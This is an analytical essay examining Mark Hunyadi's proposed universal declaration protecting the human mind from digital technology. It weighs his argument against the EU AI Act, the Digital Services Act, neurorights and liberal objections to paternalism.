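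Even a trial would miss part of Hunyadi's claim, because it would compare people who have a tool with people who do not, and both groups live in a society that already expects them to use digital technology. If a way of life changes how everyone thinks at once, it changes the control group too. Researchers would have to compare generations, or places that adopted the technology at different times, and then separate its effects from those of other differences between them.

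## Individual rights are not enough, so the mind needs its own declaration

Hunyadi argues from his account of the mind that if digital technology changes everyone's way of life at once, individual rights cannot stop it, and the law has to protect the human mind itself. He drafted a universal declaration for this purpose in his 2024 book, and in March 2026 he began collecting signatures for one.

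### A city that respects everyone's rights

His campaign, Rise for the Mind, uses the example of the smart city, an ultra-connected place that many people praise and that future societies could resemble. A resident of such a city might use apps to book the bus, see the doctor and enter the office. If the operator asks for consent before using any data and deletes it on request, the software discriminates against nobody, and anyone with a complaint can go to court through another app, then nobody has violated the resident's rights. But the resident, like everyone else in the city, still spends the day following steps set by software.

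The campaign's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can live a life organised by algorithms while companies and governments respect all their individual rights.
2. Rights rule out only what violates them, so they cannot prevent such a life.
3. Data protection law and ethics committees protect people as users of digital technology, and take it for granted that they will use it.
4. This protection makes the technology more acceptable and so helps it spread.
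5. Since the mind is what is under threat, the law should protect the mind.

Rights cannot prevent what does not violate them, but ordinary legislation can. Rights do not prevent motorways, for example, yet a democracy that wants fewer of them can use planning law and taxes. Hunyadi therefore needs a further reason to want a universal declaration instead of ordinary legislation. He gave one to La Croix in 2021, when he said that existing institutions were designed specifically to defend individual freedoms and that none was a match for the American technology giants.

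The claim that legal protection helps the technology spread has less support. The campaign points out that neither the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, nor the Federal Trade Commission in the United States has changed the digital giants' strategies. That shows the rules failed to stop the expansion, not that they helped it. Hunyadi gives a better argument in a footnote to the 2024 book, where he writes that the GDPR, by regulating how companies extract data, approves a business model that depends on extracting it. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether the same services would have spread more slowly or faster without the GDPR.

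Rights can also change. In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in Hunyadi's native Geneva approved adding a right to "digital integrity" to the cantonal constitution. It expressly includes a right to an offline life. If the courts take that seriously, an individual right could oblige the tax office to keep its counter open. The smart city might therefore conflict with rights people could gain, even though it is compatible with those most people have now.

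### Small ethics

Hunyadi criticized ethics committees long before he proposed a declaration. He calls the ethics of individual rights "small ethics" (*petite éthique*) because it concentrates on the individual and leaves the general course of things alone. In Espace éthique's *La bioéthique n'a pas l'éthique qu'elle mérite*, he cites his argument from *La Tyrannie des modes de vie* (2015) that this narrow focus leads committees to follow technology wherever it goes and "ethically launder" the innovations that flood the market. A committee can check that an application obtains consent, but it does not ask whether people want the way of life the application belongs to.

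The 2024 book contains a comic account of how companies write their digital ethics charters. A manager with a year to produce one copies from a rival firm, which had copied from the European Union. The EU had no model either, so it borrowed four principles from the American medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress and added transparency. The four were: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. Hunyadi complains that nobody designed these principles for digital technology. They suit a patient deciding whether to have an operation, who is in the room with the doctor and can refuse.

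He interprets the EU's declarations in the same way. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2021 a digital transition "centred on the human", and the EU's 2023 declaration on digital rights repeats the idea. Hunyadi thinks this wording implies that the transition is already settled and humans have to adapt to it. He notes that the 2023 text places the single market at the heart of the model, although the market is not among the values in the EU treaties. The declaration covers internet access, digital skills and online safety, he says, but does not address whether everything needs to be digital.

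### What the declaration would say

In Hunyadi's draft, "the peoples of the Earth" proclaim eight short articles. These describe the human mind as free and inalienable, and as vulnerable because the world it develops in also conditions it. They protect its "mental intimacy" from harmful intrusion and give it a right to rest and to be left alone. They add to existing human rights a right to natural relations with the world, by which Hunyadi means relations that need not pass through a machine. Nations would also promise research into the mind that goes beyond the brain, and fair access to education and culture.

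Several of these provisions look like the individual rights that Hunyadi considers inadequate. A right to be left alone, for example, belongs to a person, and a judge could apply it much like the right to privacy. Article 3 is more original. It calls for an international authority to regulate technologies that affect the mind and to authorise their sale. Article 7 provides for international sanctions against abuses.

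Hunyadi calls this body the High International Authority of the Human Mind. It would examine general trends rather than particular uses. Any device with a strong effect on minds and society would need consultation and evaluation, and perhaps a permit, before going on sale. He compares this with medicines, where no company may sell a new molecule before it has passed its trials, whereas OpenAI could release ChatGPT worldwide in late 2022 without asking anyone. The authority would not have banned ChatGPT, he writes, but it would have set conditions. Their first effect would have been to delay the launch and give societies time to prepare and debate.

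The comparison is attractive but imperfect, because a drug trial has an agreed result to measure, such as how many patients recover. Hunyadi wants the authority to judge technologies by whether the human mind flourishes, and he offers no equivalent measure. Delay could also do harm, since the authority would hold back useful products for as long as harmful ones.

He concedes that such an authority could have only moral force at first. This doesn't fit well with an article that gives it power over what companies may sell. A body with only moral authority could have published an opinion about ChatGPT, but OpenAI could still have launched the chatbot the same day.

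### The seabed model

The idea of a common heritage comes from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which the seabed beyond national jurisdiction belongs to everyone collectively and has no individual owner. Anyone who wants to explore or mine it needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which began work in 1994.

Hunyadi admires this arrangement because it is centralised, makes the will of states secondary to the nature of what they are protecting, and was meant to pass part of any profits to developing countries. He leaves profit-sharing out of his own proposal. He writes that technology should benefit all humanity, but he does not propose in any of his articles that companies pay for what they extract from minds.

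He also cites the 2023 high seas treaty, which protects biodiversity in international waters, but wrongly says that it extends the Seabed Authority's powers to genetic resources. It sets up its own conference of states and secretariat. The treaty does show, however, that states were still willing to apply the idea of common heritage four decades later.

The Seabed Authority has a double mandate, to protect the seabed and to organise mining that destroys it. Hunyadi acknowledges this and, citing a 2022 investigation by Eric Lipton of the *New York Times*, adds that mining interests have infiltrated the authority. He thinks a double mandate would do less harm in the case of the mind, because mining machinery ruins a habitat for good, while digital technology only weakens minds, which can recover. The new authority could therefore permit a great deal. It would not need to make the mind a sanctuary,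 and he thinks it should not, because a mind develops only by letting the world shape it.

The comparison has a more serious flaw, which Hunyadi does not discuss. Nobody lives on the deep seabed, so declaring it common property takes nothing from anyone. But each mind already belongs to someone, and "common heritage" is an odd name for something people want to keep as their own. Hunyadi wants to stop technology companies from appropriating the mind, but his formula does not specify how much say humanity as a whole should then have over an individual's mind.

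The seabed is also easier to regulate in practice, because few companies seek contracts and their ships are easy to see. Software companies change their products every week, and parents, teachers, novelists and priests also shape minds. The authority Hunyadi proposes would need a rule for deciding which influences require a permit. His draft mentions "technologies affecting the mind", which by his own account includes every tool.

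Finally, the seabed regime depends on states joining it. The United States, home to most of the companies Hunyadi worries about, never ratified the 1982 convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

### Rise for the Mind

The campaign launched the petition *IA : Levons-nous pour protéger l’esprit humain* on Change.org on 9 March 2026. By 24 April it had 414 signatures, very few for an appeal to the whole world, though its backers are better known than that number suggests. Its six-member ethics and scientific committee includes Giuliano da Empoli, who wrote the novel *The Kremlin Magician*, Nathalie Sonnac, a former member of the French broadcasting regulator, and Hugues Bersini, a Brussels computer scientist. The economist van Zeebroeck, also a member, complains on the Rise for the Mind website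 that European laws only adjust existing digital practices at the margins.

The appeal is milder than the book. It calls existing laws necessary but insufficient, and compares the hoped-for declaration to the Declaration of the Rights of Man as a historic marker. It proposes no authority, permits or sanctions. The declaration's title is also unsettled, since the appeal calls for a declaration "on the Sovereignty of the Human Mind" but ends with the hope that one on "the Rights of the Human Mind" will be recognized.

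Hunyadi's position on innovation is also unclear. In the Rise for the Mind letter, the campaign says it does not want to slow innovation, but elsewhere on its site it faults existing laws because they are not intended to slow the expansion of digital technology and in fact encourage it. These statements might be compatible if engineers could invent as fast as they like while society took its time deciding what becomes compulsory. But the authority in the 2024 book would have delayed ChatGPT's release, which a company would reasonably call slowing innovation.

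A declaration could matter even with no authority behind it. Hunyadi argues that the Declaration of the Rights of Man, whatever its faults, changed how people saw themselves. It did, but the National Assembly adopted that declaration in 1789, and the campaign has not yet found a body that would adopt its text.

### The Cannes Declaration

A month before launching the appeal, Hunyadi signed the International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026). Participants in the forum signed it on 12 February at an AI festival in Cannes and present it as a continuation of earlier declarations, including his own.

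They are more concerned with persuasion than with convenience. They worry mainly that users will form what feels like an intimate relationship with AI that behaves like a person, and that the AI will then influence what they believe and choose. They describe a "capitalism of minds" based on learning from what people confide. They want clear limits on services designed to simulate intimacy, warnings about dependency, easy ways out, and safeguards against covert manipulation in politics, education and employment. They also ask public authorities to name and take concrete measures within twelve months.

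These demands are much easier to turn into law than the flourishing of the mind, because an inspector can check, for example, whether a chatbot tries to make a user feel guilty for logging off. Some of the people making them also know how laws are made. According to DataEthics.eu's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* (2026), the signatories include Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser at the European Commission.

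However, the text fits poorly with Hunyadi's larger argument. It relies on fundamental rights and calls for enforceable AI law and more European AI models that companies and public institutions can freely reuse. Those models would reduce Europe's dependence on a handful of foreign firms, but they would also expand the digital ecosystem whose spread Hunyadi accuses the EU of encouraging.

### What European law already does

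Two EU laws go well beyond protecting data. The appeal therefore describes European law too narrowly when it says that current regulations protect users' data but not users themselves from the effects of the technological ecosystem.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when a system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The act also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess risks, including harm to "society as a whole".

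The Digital Services Act comes closer still to what Hunyadi wants. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to public debate, elections and mental well-being. They must do this every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks, if necessary by redesigning the service, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they don't comply.

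The Commission has used these powers. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and within four months the company agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU for good. In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised feed also broke the law. These are design features and have little to do with data protection.

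Hunyadi's best reply is that both laws still target services that do something wrong. Under the AI Act, there must be both a distorted decision and a significant harm. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan every meal, trip and birthday speech, and is delighted with the results, has suffered neither, yet Hunyadi expects that person's imagination to go numb. The Digital Services Act covers wider harms, but each platform assesses its own service, and no one assesses what happens when school, work, shopping and the tax office all move online. He warned in the book that examining risks "right by right" and application by application loses sight of the overall effect.

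That reply defends his claim about the combined effect, but it doesn't show that a new declaration is the remedy. The EU could instead amend a law it already enforces, adding a duty to assess cumulative effects.

### Freedom of thought and neurorights

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already guarantees freedom of thought, and the International Forum on Digital and Democracy argues that this guarantee must now include protection against manipulation on an industrial scale. In a footnote, it points to UNESCO's work on "neurorights", which concern interference with brain activity. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. A separate petition,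 *Mind Matters*, asks for a right to "cognitive liberty", covering mental privacy, autonomy and integrity.

Neurorights address a different fear from Hunyadi's. They would stop a company from reading a person's thoughts through a headset, but the smart city's resident could still need an app to catch the bus even if all their thoughts stayed private. They also wouldn't protect "mental intimacy", because it contains no secrets that anyone could steal.

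Freedom of thought is harder for Hunyadi to set aside. If judges interpreted it as broadly as the Cannes signatories want, it could cover feeds and chatbots designed to influence what people think. Judges have broadened old rights before, and they may find it easier to extend a right that states already recognise than to apply a new one to "the mind". Freedom of thought would still not cover people who are simply used to convenience, since nobody has manipulated them.

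### Advertising did it first

In a comment on the Cannes text, the Canadian education technology writer Downes (2026) said that commercial media and advertising had long manipulated thought on a large scale. He calls advertising "the original fake news" and notes that Cannes is also famous for it.

He is right that manipulation is not new, which counts against any claim that the mind was free before chatbots. But AI can still add to it. Unlike a billboard, which shows everyone the same picture regardless of how they respond, a chatbot can adapt its appeal to one person, detect whether it worked and try again, while that person thinks of it as a friend. European law also treats the two differently. The AI Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

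Downes's objection is weaker against the argument in Hunyadi's books, which is more about dependence than persuasion. People don't depend on advertisements in this way, since they can ignore one and still get on the bus. But the history of advertising suggests that societies can limit an influence on minds without first defining the mind. The EU has banned subliminal advertising on television for decades, and many countries have banned tobacco advertising.

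### Who judges a way of life

*Comment le libéralisme produit le paternalisme* (Hunyadi, 2019), published in the Catholic review *Études*, argues that liberalism itself imposes ways of life that individuals cannot escape, from the rule of numbers to the hold of technology. Because liberalism leaves questions about the good life to private preference, it has no way to judge these ways of life in public, and they take hold by default. Hunyadi thus turns the charge of paternalism back on liberals, who may object that if adults like their digital lives, nobody has any business telling them that their minds are going to sleep.

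This is a good answer to anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral. When a town loses its last bank branch, people who preferred it have lost an option, even if everyone respected their rights. But "paternalism" normally means interfering with people for their own good, and a bank that shuts a branch to save money is not doing that. Hunyadi has shown that liberal societies put pressure on people, but that does not entitle an authority to apply a different pressure.

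A liberal could support an authority that kept counters open and let employees ignore messages in the evening, because both measures give people more choice. But withholding a chatbot from adults who want it, on the ground that it would make them less imaginative, is paternalism, which Hunyadi accused the Belgian authorities of during the pandemic. His draft would also let international bodies punish "abuse against the human mind" without defining it, and a government that censors its critics could easily describe their writings as harmful intrusions.
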